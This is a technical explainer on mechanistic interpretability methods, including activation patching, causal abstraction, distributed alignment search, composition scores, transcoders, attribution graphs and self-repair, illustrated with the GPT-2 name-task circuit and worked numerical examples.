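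| "When Paul and Anna …, Paul gave" | Unrelated | Switched | −1.96 |
| "When Mary and John …, Mary gave" | Switched | Switched | −3.16 |

Both signals matter, but position matters more. Switching only the position is enough to make the model prefer "John" on average, while switching only the name isn't. Wang and colleagues summarise the results as a sum of two effects:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

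Each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the switched one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 for unrelated names. The reported average error is 7% of the original logit difference. All six measured values are higher than the formula's, by about 0.28 on average, so something other than these two signals may slightly favour the right name.

The word "position" is still ambiguous, because switching the two names changes both where the first "John" is in the text and how far it is from the second. To separate these, Wang and colleagues patched from sentences with a longer beginning but the same distance between the two occurrences. The logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57, so the signal seems to be about the distance. They don't know exactly how the model encodes it.

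They also looked for where the position signal comes from. Patching the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads with activations from sentences where the position was switched lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-Inhibition Heads did. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect. The earlier heads therefore supply the position but very little information about the name, which the S-Inhibition Heads could read directly at the second "John".

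*MIB* (2025) reuses the two signals as variables in its causal variable track, leaving out the unrelated names.

### Testing an algorithm by swapping values

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) turned such experiments into a general test called an interchange intervention. The researcher writes a simple algorithm that might explain the network, matches its intermediate variables to locations in the network, and makes the same swap in both. If the outputs always agree, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description that stays correct under interventions.

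Suppose a network adds three digits, $a + b + c$. The hypothesis is that it first computes $S = a + b$ at some location $L$ and then adds $c$. The test works as follows:

1. Run the network on the base input (1, 2, 3), which gives 6.
2. Run it on the source input (4, 5, 6) and save the activation at $L$.
3. Run the base input again with the saved activation at $L$.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm. It sets $S$ to 4 + 5 = 9, so the predicted output is 9 + 3 = 12.

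Geiger and colleagues use these numbers to illustrate the swap, but a result of 12 would not show that $L$ holds $a + b$. Each digit of the source is 3 larger than in the base, so replacing any two of them gives 12. A source of (4, 8, 5) separates the possibilities:

| What $L$ holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 8, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the output depends on | 6 | 6 |
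| $a$ | 9 | 9 |
| $b$ | 9 | 12 |
| $a + b$ | 12 | 15 |
| $a + c$ | 12 | 11 |
| $b + c$ | 12 | 14 |
| $a + b + c$ | 15 | 17 |

The formal definition avoids this problem by requiring agreement for every pair of inputs. If each input is three digits from 0 to 9, there are a million ordered pairs, which a computer could test, but nobody can test every pair of English sentences.

No number of successful swaps of the whole activation at $L$ can show whether $L$ holds only the sum of $a$ and $b$ or holds them separately for a later layer to add, because the output would be the same in both cases. Telling these cases apart requires swapping only part of $L$. If swapping some part replaces $a$ alone, so that the source (4, 8, 5) gives 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, then $L$ holds more than the sum.

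Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs on which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Geiger and colleagues applied the test to models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their algorithm was the logical procedure that had generated the correct answers. A model based on BERT, an earlier transformer, got 88% of the test questions right and partly followed the procedure's structure. A non-transformer model with 46% accuracy showed no such structure.

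Geiger and colleagues argue that this is better evidence than a probing classifier provides, because a probe can detect information the network never uses. A swap at a location the network does not use would leave the output unchanged and fail the test.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) extends the definition to swaps in which the inserted value comes from a run that already had an intervention. Path patching is an example, since the query it inserts comes from a run with one altered head.

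### Swaps that should change nothing

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests the opposite kind of prediction, that an intervention will leave the output unchanged. A hypothesis about what an activation carries also implies which inputs should give interchangeable activations. If $L$ holds only $a + b$, the network should still answer 6 for the input (1, 2, 3) when $L$'s activation is replaced with its activation on (3, 0, 7), because $a + b$ is 3 for both inputs.

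The researcher replaces many activations at once with activations from other, randomly chosen inputs. If an activation is relevant under the hypothesis, its replacement must come from an input that matches the original on whatever the hypothesis treats as relevant. If it is irrelevant, the replacement can come from any input. If the model then performs much worse, the hypothesis has left out something that matters.

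This test is good at catching omissions but poor at catching unnecessary detail. Someone who claims that $L$ holds $a$ and $b$ separately may replace its activation only with activations from inputs that have the same $a$ and the same $b$. The simpler hypothesis also allows these replacements, so the more detailed claim faces a weaker test. In the extreme case, a hypothesis that treats every detail of the input as relevant allows no replacements and passes automatically.

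### Learning which part to swap

Both tests need a location for the variable, but the variable may share its neurons with other variables. Suppose two neurons hold $s + t$ and $s - t$, where $s$ is the sum we want to test and $t is another quantity. With $s = 3$ and $t = 1$ the base activation is (4, 2), and with $s = 9$ and $t = 5$ the source activation is (14, 4). The swap should change $s$ to 9 and leave $t$ at 1. Swapping the first neuron gives (14, 2), which corresponds to $s = 8$ and $t = 6$, so both values are wrong. Swapping only the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) gives (10, 8), which corresponds to the intended values.

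Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such directions. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced it. For a set of perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of $P$, the patched activation is

$$h_b + P P^{\top}(h_s - h_b)$$

The researcher fixes the number of vectors in advance. Gradient descent then adjusts $P$, but not the model's weights, until the model's outputs after the swap match the algorithm's as well as possible.

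Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, used DAS to look for the position signal in GPT-2. They searched for a single direction that encodes whether the repeated name comes first in the sentence. At the last token, interchange intervention accuracy was about 11% in the residual stream entering layer 8, 48% in the output of that layer's attention block and 69% in the stream leaving the layer. Leaving out either of the layer's two S-Inhibition Heads, 8.6 and 8.10, lowered the accuracy most.

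No single head in layer 8 scored above 0%, and those two heads together scored less than 20%. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that the information is spread over many heads. The low scores may also partly reflect the measure, which only counts answers that change. When Wang and colleagues switched the position signal in all four S-Inhibition Heads at once, the average logit difference only fell to −0.99, so a single head could carry its full share of the signal without ever flipping an answer.

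### An effect through a dormant route

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda show that a method free to choose its direction can find one that changes the model's behaviour even if the model doesn't use it to carry the variable. They build such a direction from two others. The first has different values on the two prompts but doesn't affect later components. The second can change the output, but is normally dormant because it has the same value on both prompts.

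Take an activation with two coordinates, where later components read only the second. It is (−1, 0) on the base prompt and (1, 0) on the source prompt. Patching along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives

$$(-1, 0) + \big(v\cdot(2, 0)\big)\,v = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The second coordinate is now 1, a value it doesn't have on either prompt, and the output changes. Patching the whole activation would give (1, 0) and leave the output unchanged.

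The hidden layer of an MLP can contain many such pairs. In GPT-2 small, an MLP's 3,072 neurons write to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation have no effect on the MLP's output. Using DAS, Makelov and colleagues found a direction in one MLP that seemed to encode the position signal, although that MLP contributes very little to the name circuit. They also found a direction for the same signal in the residual stream, and further experiments supported that direction's role in the model's computation.

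They detect the illusion by removing the part of a direction that the next matrix ignores and checking whether the remainder still has the effect. Wu and colleagues object that this test can reject a good direction. Their example is a small network that turns an input $x$ into the hidden activation $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second unit plus the third, which is $x$. The third unit carries the signal, and replacing its value for $x = 1$ with its value for $x' = 5$ changes the output from 1 to 5. If one first removes the part of this direction that the output ignores, the patch raises the output only to 1.8, which is 20% of the original change.

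The same calculation for the suspicious direction, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, gives 2.6, or 40% of the effect, so here the test ranks the two directions in the wrong order. If the remainder is rescaled to length 1, as Makelov's team did in their code, both directions keep their whole effect. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the problem worse, which it doesn't in this example. But the test still can't distinguish the two directions, so the criticism holds for this network, although its one-dimensional output makes it a special case.

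The reply also questions the experimental evidence. The direction that reduced the logit difference by 46.7% changed the answer as predicted in only 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues point out that a model's probability for the right name could fall from 0.505 to 0.5025, which would halve the logit difference without changing the model's behavior. Another experiment, on factual recall, trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, which risks overfitting.

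They also reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later components ignore, and that a learned direction that includes some of this variation is a fact about the network's geometry. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why part of an activation should have an effect that the whole activation can't. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of two parts could cancel in normal operation, but they find it implausible that nearly every MLP between two communicating components would contain such a pair.

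### When a part has more effect than the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) gives a more general account. For small changes, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching all of it. In the example with two coordinates, patching along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ moves the second coordinate by 1 and patching along $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ moves it by −1, so patching both leaves it unchanged. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect, and a large effect doesn't mean that the part isolates a variable cleanly.

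Such excesses are common in published results. On CausalGym, a benchmark for these methods, the median DAS score is two to three times that of swapping the whole activation. The main reason seems to be the usual training objective, cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a larger effect after the swap has already changed the answer. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, a direction trained this way on movie reviews moved the output three times as far as replacing the entire prompt did. Tanyel and Ayvaz then trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the prompt, which brought the effect at the last state before the output close to its target in fourteen models.

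Whole-activation patching is a useful control because it has no learned parameters. If swapping the whole activation at a location leaves the output unchanged, but swapping only a learned direction there produces the expected change, the rest of the activation may be cancelling the direction's effect in the full swap. The researcher needs a reason to believe this before attributing the variable to the model.

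### How flexible may the map be?

DAS normally allows only a rotation of the activation before the swap, which assumes that the model represents variables along straight directions. Evidence suggests that some networks also use curved representations, which more flexible maps could capture. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the test becomes trivial if any map is allowed, because practically any algorithm can then be mapped onto any network that solves the task.

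The argument depends mainly on two assumptions, that every input leaves a distinct activation in each layer and that any required output can be produced by some activation in each layer. An unrestricted map can then identify the exact inputs behind a swap, compute the algorithm's answer itself, and select an activation that produces that answer, so the network only has to convert the selected activation into the output.

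The proof doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn one. Their algorithm for the name task had one intermediate variable, the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear map, they reached near-perfect interchange intervention accuracy on held-out sentences, even in Pythia models with random weights. The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map fitted the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Linear maps came close to that fit only in the fully trained model.

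This makes a strong case for simple maps, but even a simple map can mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) allowed only a rotation followed by a linear transformation of two coordinates. It tested a deliberately absurd rule for English, that a masculine subject takes "is" and a feminine one "are". In Pythia-1B, it found a coordinate that appeared to implement this rule. Swapping the coordinate's value between "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" shifted the model towards the verb form given by the rule. The map had linked a direction that separates the two genders to another that affects the verb, though the model doesn't use gender to choose between "is" and "are".

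Their second case tests a hypothesis that a researcher might believe. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, perhaps by storing whether to carry a one. If so, inserting the stored value from "18 and 11", which needs no carry, into "27 and 64" should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone failed to find a variable that worked this way, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded. When they ablated the two-dimensional subspace that the map used, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after ablating random subspaces. Backup components could have hidden a larger loss. But the same information about carrying could also be linked to changes in the answer other than 10, which would make no sense if the map had found the model's own carry variable.

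The direction that changes the output may be active in normal use, unlike the dormant direction that Makelov and colleagues describe. The patched activation can therefore look ordinary, so checking for unusual values may not expose the problem. Sutter and colleagues instead mapped how the output changed across the two learned coordinates. In both spurious cases, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the output. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, the two directions could be aligned.

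Passing the test supports a claim about function only for the hypothesis, inputs and kinds of map tested. It shows that, on similar inputs, changing this part of the activation changes the output as the hypothesized algorithm predicts. It doesn't exclude other algorithms, and Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work on toy models in which several algorithms fit the same network. The claim about the S-Inhibition Heads is comparatively secure because Wang and colleagues swapped the heads' entire outputs without training a map, so a learned direction can't have created the effect. A convincing case for the carry variable would need a map that works on unseen sums but fails when the task is to add 7 instead of 10. It would also need an ablation that damages addition.

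## Can connections be read from what components compute?

Patching finds a connection by changing an activation while the model runs. Another method is to compare the heads' weights, which determine the directions each head can read from and write to. If one head can write to directions that a later head can read from, the two can communicate.

### Three ways for one head to feed another

An earlier attention head can affect a later one through the later head's queries, keys or values. Induction heads rely on an earlier head affecting their keys, which is called key composition. In "Ann left. Ann", the previous-token head writes information at "left" that makes the induction head's key there match its query at the second "Ann".

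Query composition could produce the same attention pattern. An earlier head would attend from the second "Ann" to the first and copy the first one's position, and the later head's query would then look for the next position. GPT-2 could in principle do this because it adds position vectors to the stream. Some models use positions only to calculate attention, so they would first have to work out the positions again. The tutorial *Induction heads* points this out, and its author knows of no evidence that it happens. In value composition, A supplies the information that B moves.

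Elhage and colleagues measure all three with a composition score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\lVert M\,W_{OV}^{A}\rVert_F}{\lVert M\rVert_F\,\lVert W_{OV}^{A}\rVert_F}$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The matrix $M$ depends on which of B's inputs the researcher is testing:

| Input of B | $M$ | What A changes | Example from the name task |
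|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | $(W_{QK}^{B})^{\top}$ | What B looks for | S-Inhibition Heads to Name Movers |
| Keys | $W_{QK}^{B}$ | Which positions match | Previous Token Heads to Induction Heads |
| Values | $W_{OV}^{B}$ | What B moves | Duplicate Token Heads to S-Inhibition Heads |

In a two-layer model without MLPs, the key scores were high between previous-token heads and induction heads. These scores measure only the size of the matrix product, but the product also contains evidence of function. Elhage and colleagues combined it with the token embeddings and found that it tended to raise attention where the tokens matched, as the account of induction requires. In this small model, they could use the same product to learn both that two heads could connect and what the connection would do.

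### Splitting a head into single directions

Composition scores are much noisier in GPT-2 small. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) found that heads known to interact on the name task did not reliably score higher than random ones. A head in this model can write along 64 independent directions, and a later head may read only one or two of them.

For example, suppose A writes along axis 1 with strength 10 and along axis 2 with strength 1, while B reads axes 2 and 3 with strength 1 each. The heads share axis 2, but their score is only $1/(\sqrt{101}\times\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.07$, because nearly all of A's strength is on an axis that B doesn't read. For the part of A that writes along axis 2, the score is $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$.

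A singular value decomposition divides a real head in this way:

$$W_{OV} = \sum_{i=0}^{63} s_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Component $i$ reads along the direction $v_i$ and writes along $u_i$ with strength $s_i$. Merullo and colleagues scored the components separately. Component 2 of head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above the average for that head's components when paired with the queries of Name Mover 9.9. Duplicate Token Head 3.0 reached the values of head 7.9 mainly through two components. Merullo and colleagues found no similarly small set of components for key composition, which they tested from head 4.11 to induction head 5.5.

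To check that the model uses these channels, they deleted single components from the weights and measured how much more attention head 9.9 paid to the correct name than to the other one. Deleting the highest-scoring component of one S-Inhibition Head usually lowered this difference by 7% to 14%, though head 7.3 had little effect. They also kept only one component in each of these heads. The difference fell from about 0.7 to 0.3 when they kept the highest-scoring components, and to 0.04 when they kept the strongest ones, so 9.9 does not necessarily read what a head writes most strongly.

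To test what the channel carries, the researchers replaced the output of head 8.10 with a vector on the single line that its component 1 writes along. Moving the vector one way made head 9.9 avoid the first name, and moving it the other way made the head avoid the second, whichever name the sentence repeated. This agrees with the position signal that Wang and colleagues found by patching.

The experiment also avoids part of the problem with learned directions, because its direction comes from the weights rather than from training it to change the answer. Patching the channel between matched prompts reduced the logit difference by 97.5% and changed the answer as predicted in 35% of cases. Patching a direction that Makelov and colleagues had trained to change the answer reduced the logit difference by 111.5% and changed the answer as predicted in 45.1% of cases.

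The same channel seems to select items from lists. In one task, GPT-2 reads a list of objects to buy, then a second list with one object missing, and has to name the missing object. For lists of three objects, setting three S-Inhibition components according to the position of the right answer raised accuracy from 64% to 86%. This shows that the channel can direct the model to an item, but it doesn't provide a usable fix, because the researchers needed the answer to choose the setting.

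Merullo and colleagues also report finding almost the whole name circuit without running the model. They started from component 6 of head 7.9 and scored its connections to other heads, and many heads from the published circuit stood out. However, the starting point came from earlier experiments, and the researchers judged the result by eye against the published circuit. Someone studying an unfamiliar behaviour would have no such starting point and no known circuit for comparison.

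### Measuring direction without strength

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* offers another way to stop strong directions from dominating the score. It ignores strength entirely and measures only how far two sets of directions overlap. Let the columns of $U$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span everything A can write, and let those of $U'$ span everything B's queries, keys or values can read. The projection kernel is

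$$\text{PK} = \lVert U^{\top}U'\rVert_F^2$$

For two heads in GPT-2 small, the kernel ranges from 0 for no overlap to 64 for complete overlap. In the example with numbered axes, the heads share one axis, so the kernel is 1. If B read axes 1 and 3 instead, the kernel would still be 1, but the composition score would rise from 0.07 to 0.70.

In a two-layer model, the kernel for keys was high only between the two previous-token heads and the strongest induction head. Only one of these pairs stood out in the composition score, which was also fairly high for many unrelated pairs. In GPT-2 small, the two measures had rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89 over all pairs of heads, but only −0.25 to 0.19 among pairs in the top 3% of either measure. Part of this drop is due to the selection, since restricting a comparison to extreme pairs lowers the correlation. Even so, the two measures would give a researcher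 quite different lists of top pairs to investigate.

The kernel's list fits the name circuit better in some places. Its top query connections include the one from S-Inhibition Head 8.10 to Name Mover 9.6. But only one of its top value connections is between heads with known roles, and head 4.7 scores highly with the keys of many later heads, which suggests a general overlap more than a specialised connection.

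The kernel is also easier to apply to newer models. Many of them rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on position, so they have no single QK matrix. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot calculate their query and key scores for these models. The kernel doesn't need a single QK matrix because it compares A's output with B's queries or keys separately. The study also applied it to a small Qwen2 model.

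### Connections that a prompt may not use

A match in the weights does not show that the model uses the connection. The strongest query connection to head 9.9 that Merullo and colleagues found comes from component 0 of head 8.3, which is not in the name circuit. Removing it changed 9.9's preference for the correct name by less than 0.01.

Weights alone can't predict this because the effect also depends on the activations. If A actually writes $o_i$ at position $i$, its contribution to B's attention score for position $j$ through the query is

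$$\frac{o_i^{\top}\,W_{QK}^{B}\,x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

apart from normalisation. If A attends to irrelevant tokens, $o_i$ may contain almost nothing along the shared direction. Even a strong signal has no effect if it raises B's scores for all positions equally, because the softmax responds only to differences between them.

Head 8.3 may still matter in other texts. In sentences such as "I saw the book. I am reading the", it gave the object about 35% of its attention when the object suited the verb and 5% when it didn't. On average, head 9.9 gave 9% of its attention to the word that 8.3 attended to. Steering the residual stream along component 0's output direction raised this to 12%, but the results were inconsistent across examples. Head 8.3 could be directing 9.9 to words worth copying, but these results only weakly support that.

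### From heads to learned features

The directions inside a head come without labels, whereas people can often interpret learned features. A sparse autoencoder describes an activation $a$ as

$$a = \sum_i z_i\,d_i + \varepsilon$$

Each feature has a fixed direction $d_i$ and an activation $z_i$ that is usually zero. The error $\varepsilon$ is what the features don't reproduce.

Sparse feature circuits, which Marks and colleagues introduced in 2024, use such features as nodes and estimate their effects with gradients. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a 2025 post, explains that the SAE error also becomes a node. The gradients only approximate the effects, because an MLP between two features may combine them through thousands of neurons.

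*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) replaces the MLP instead. A transcoder takes the MLP's input and predicts its output through sparse features. Each feature has an input direction $e$, which determines what activates it, and an output direction $d$, which determines what it writes. A source feature $s$ contributes

$$z_s\,(d_s\cdot e_t)$$

to the input of a later target feature $t$. If the source has an activation of 3 and the match between the two directions is 0.4, the contribution is $3\times0.4=1.2$. The match depends only on the weights and gives the possible connection. The activation depends on the prompt, so if the source is inactive, the contribution is 0. The target may also stay inactive despite receiving 1.2 if other features lower its input enough.

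When an attention head carries the signal between positions, the contribution is $z_s\,A_{ij}\,(e_t^{\top}W_{OV}\,d_s)$. For example, a source activation of $z_s = 3$, an attention weight of $A_{ij} = 0.5$ and a match after the OV matrix of $e_t^{\top}W_{OV}\,d_s = 0.4$ give a contribution of 0.6.

The vectors that define what a feature responds to and what it writes also determine its connections. But a researcher can calculate the strength of a connection between two features without knowing what either represents, so their labels need separate evidence.

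### Attribution graphs

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, used transcoder edges to map how a model processes a single prompt. Ordinary transcoders often find similar features in several consecutive layers, which makes the maps large. Anthropic's researchers therefore used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They build an attribution graph in five steps:

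1. Run the model on the prompt and save its activations, attention patterns and normalisation scales.
2. Replace the MLPs with the transcoder's features, and add an error term wherever the features don't match the original output.
3. Freeze the attention patterns and normalisation scales, and calculate each active feature's contribution to later features and to the output logits.
4. Remove nodes and edges with little influence on the output.
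5. Label the remaining features and group those that seem to do the same job.

Freezing makes the contributions linear, so they add up to a feature's input. If a feature's input is 2.0, with 1.2 from a labelled feature and 0.8 from an error node, the graph leaves 40% of the input unexplained, because error nodes have no labels and no incoming edges. A path through the labelled features may therefore omit a large part of the computation.

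Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly and looking at the output tokens it promotes. They also tested whether Claude could use this information to guess which of two similar prompts would activate the feature.

The edges describe the replacement model. Adding the error terms makes its activations match the original model's on this prompt, but doesn't guarantee that the original MLPs reach their outputs in the same way. To test a graph, researchers strengthen or suppress a group of features in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as expected from the graph. A successful test supports the proposed influence, but a test that measures only the output cannot confirm each edge on the path to it.

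### Explaining where the heads attend

Because the attention patterns are frozen, an attribution graph can show what a head moved but not why it attended there. Later in 2025, Kamath and colleagues studied how features produce the attention itself. The attention score is a product of the streams at two positions, so one can divide it into a term for each pair of features:

$$\frac{z_a\,z_b\,\big(d_a^{\top}W_{QK}\,d_b\big)}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

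Feature $a$ is at the position that attends, and feature $b$ is at the position it attends to. This resembles a composition score for two features, but it includes their activations and keeps the sign, so it can show which features raise or lower the head's attention on this prompt.

Explaining an edge also requires finding which heads carry it. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) recalculated edges with one head blocked at a time and took the difference as that head's share. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", features for "large" connect directly to the answer "small" in GPT-2's graph. It took more than 40 heads to account for 80% of that connection, so a single arrow between two labelled features can hide a complicated circuit of heads.

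In a version of GPT-2 trained to use fewer attention links, five heads were enough. Features for "opposite" and "large" mainly determined their keys, and features that respond to words in quotation marks or brackets mainly determined their queries. Draye and colleagues say this agrees with the analysis by Kamath's team.

### When a transcoder skips a step

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a study from February 2026, argues that these transcoders can replace a calculation in several steps with a shortcut. The researchers built a two-layer network by hand to compute

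$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

where XOR is true if exactly one of its inputs is true. The first layer computes the two XORs, and the second layer checks whether both are true. Cutting the connection between the layers breaks the network.

A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the network's outputs on all 16 possible inputs without using any second-layer features. Four of its first-layer features each detected one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true and wrote the final answer directly. Another four detected when one XOR was false. The transcoder had learned a lookup table, so its graph contained no path from the XORs to the answer. Separate transcoders for each layer did find the second step.

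The training penalty encourages such shortcuts. It grows mainly with the number of active features, and increases little when a feature writes to more layers. Some versions also penalise the length of a feature's output vectors, but they concatenate the vectors for all layers before measuring the length, so four vectors of length 1 count as $\sqrt{4}=2$ instead of 4. Writing the final answer early can therefore add less to the penalty than activating another feature in a later layer.

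Real models show signs of the same tendency. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers of active features across layers. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the contribution to the top output in the cross-layer graphs came from features in the first two layers. In the per-layer graphs, it came from features throughout the model.

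The two kinds of transcoder also led to different explanations of how Gemma continues the MIT software licence with the word "sell". In the per-layer graph, features for words about selling combined with features for lists of present-tense verbs. The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to the verb features and suggested a memorised answer based on the preceding tokens. Suppressing the verb features in Gemma changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect in a made-up licence. These features were active at the expected positions in 11 of 20 new prompts with verb lists and in none of the controls.

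This is good evidence that the verb features capture something the model uses and the cross-layer graph left out, but it doesn't establish that the rest of the per-layer graph is right. The researchers acknowledge that the per-layer transcoder could have introduced intermediate steps that the model doesn't use, and that a lookup table is much easier to learn for 16 inputs than for ordinary language. They propose penalising each layer's output vector separately, but a commenter who had tried this on Qwen 3 saw little change in how the active features were distributed over the layers.

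A more direct test of a suspicious shortcut is to block the signal between two layers in the original model. The behaviour should largely survive if the later layer only strengthens a feature that is already present, but fail if that layer needs the earlier layer's result for a new calculation.

### Learning importance and role together

Another approach is to look for important components and their functions in the same search. In September 2026, Zheng, He and colleagues proposed *S3martCirc*, which gives every head and MLP neuron three scores that should sum to one. They represent the probabilities that the component is unimportant, passes information on largely unchanged ("passthrough"), or transforms it ("functional").

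Training alternates between two objectives. One selects components that preserve the model's predictions and give the right answer. The other assigns roles by comparing the similarities between tokens before and after the component:

$$\text{FI}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert \text{Sim}(X)-\text{Sim}(Y)\rVert_F}{\lVert \text{Sim}(X)\rVert_F}$$

Here $X$ is the component's input, $Y$ is its output, and $\text{Sim}$ lists the cosine similarity of every pair of tokens. If a prompt has two tokens whose similarity falls from 0.8 to 0.2, $\text{FI}$ is $0.6/0.8=0.75$. The role objective rewards the functional label by $\text{FI}$ and the passthrough label by $1/\text{FI}$, so it favours "functional" when $\text{FI}$ is above 1 and "passthrough" when $\text{FI}$ is below 1, as in this example.

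To evaluate a circuit, Zheng and colleagues removed its components from the full model and measured the fall in accuracy. One of their tasks was to complete three-letter acronyms. The table compares the method with activation patching, usually the strongest alternative:

| Model and task | Activation patching: components | Fall in accuracy | S3martCirc: components | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
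| GPT-2, acronyms | 35.0 | 54.7% | 60.3 | 97.5% |
| GPT-2, name task | 39.3 | 70.7% | 76.0 | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, name task | 13.0 | 59.2% | 35.0 | 69.0% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, acronyms | 32.0 | 100% | 12.0 | 100% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, name task | 12.0 | 33.0% | 16.3 | 100% |

The Qwen figures for activation patching come from a single run. In GPT-2, S3martCirc did more damage but also removed almost twice as many components, so the comparison is uneven. The number of components removed doesn't by itself explain the result, since removing about 77 random components had no effect on the name task. These tests show that the selected components are necessary, but not that they can perform the task by themselves.

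The role objective affected the search. When the researchers finished selecting components before assigning roles, accuracy on acronyms fell by only 4.3%, compared with 97.5% for alternating training. But an objective can improve selection even if the assigned roles are wrong. S3martCirc recovered four of the eight heads in a published acronym circuit. The roles it assigned to two of them matched the published account, while the other two can perform either of two roles, depending on the experiment.

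The two roles are also hard to match to existing labels. Zheng and colleagues classify Name Movers as functional, although these heads copy names, which sounds more like passing information on. The measure is even cruder for a single MLP neuron, which outputs one number per token. Cosine similarity keeps only the sign of that number, so the score ignores how active the neuron is. S3martCirc therefore automates a coarse description of processing, and a researcher would still have to determine what information each component handles.

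### Training a model with fewer connections

Draye and colleagues change the model instead of the search. They add a gate that opens or closes each attention link between two tokens, then continue training to close as many links as possible while keeping the loss near its original value. The target loss was 3.50 for GPT-2, whose original loss was 3.48, and 2.29 for OLMo-7B, whose original loss was 2.25. After this training, GPT-2 used only 0.22% of its attention links and OLMo-7B used 0.44%.

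The circuits also became smaller. To explain 90% of the logit difference on a task that repeats a string of letters, ordinary GPT-2 needed 61 heads and the sparse version needed nine. Across all tasks and both models, the sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention links. In GPT-2's attribution graphs, explaining 90% of an edge took on average 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer links between tokens. Calculating the contributions behind one graph took minutes instead of hours.

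These gains make it much more practical to study features and heads together, but the circuits describe the retrained model, which may not solve a task in the same way as the original even if its loss is similar. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) raises a related concern that, in models with few non-zero weights, a node may play a different role once researchers have pruned the rest of the model. A researcher would have to patch the corresponding heads in ordinary GPT-2 before using the nine-head circuit to explain it.

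## What follows when the two kinds of evidence disagree?

Suppose direct logit attribution shows that a head adds 2 to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", but ablating the head lowers the difference by only 0.5 because a later head, which normally contributes nothing here, then adds 1.5. The ablation has a direct effect of −2 and a total effect of −0.5, so a researcher using the direct effect would put the head at the centre of the circuit, while one using the total effect might leave it out.

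Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between the two effects:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Self-repair is the total change in the output minus the change in the head's direct effect. In the example, it is −0.5 − (−2) = 1.5.

### Backup or erasure

The same two measurements can come from a different process. The later component may be a backup that starts working when the head is missing, or it may have been erasing most of the head's output all along, as later heads did to head 0.2 in GELU-4L:

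| Process | Head, before ablation | Later component, before | Sum | Head, after ablation | Later component, after | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Erasure | 2 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both rows, the direct effect is −2 and the total effect is −0.5. But with a backup, the head's full 2 points reach the output of the intact model, while with erasure only 0.5 points do. A researcher can distinguish the two cases by measuring the direct effect of every later component before and after the ablation.

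In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared each layer's direct contribution to the output with the effect of ablating that layer. They used a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters and 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time by replacing its activations with those from other prompts. They expected this to do at least as much damage as removing the layer's direct contribution alone, since it might also disrupt later layers. For most layers and prompts, the ablation did less damage than removing the direct contribution alone would have done.

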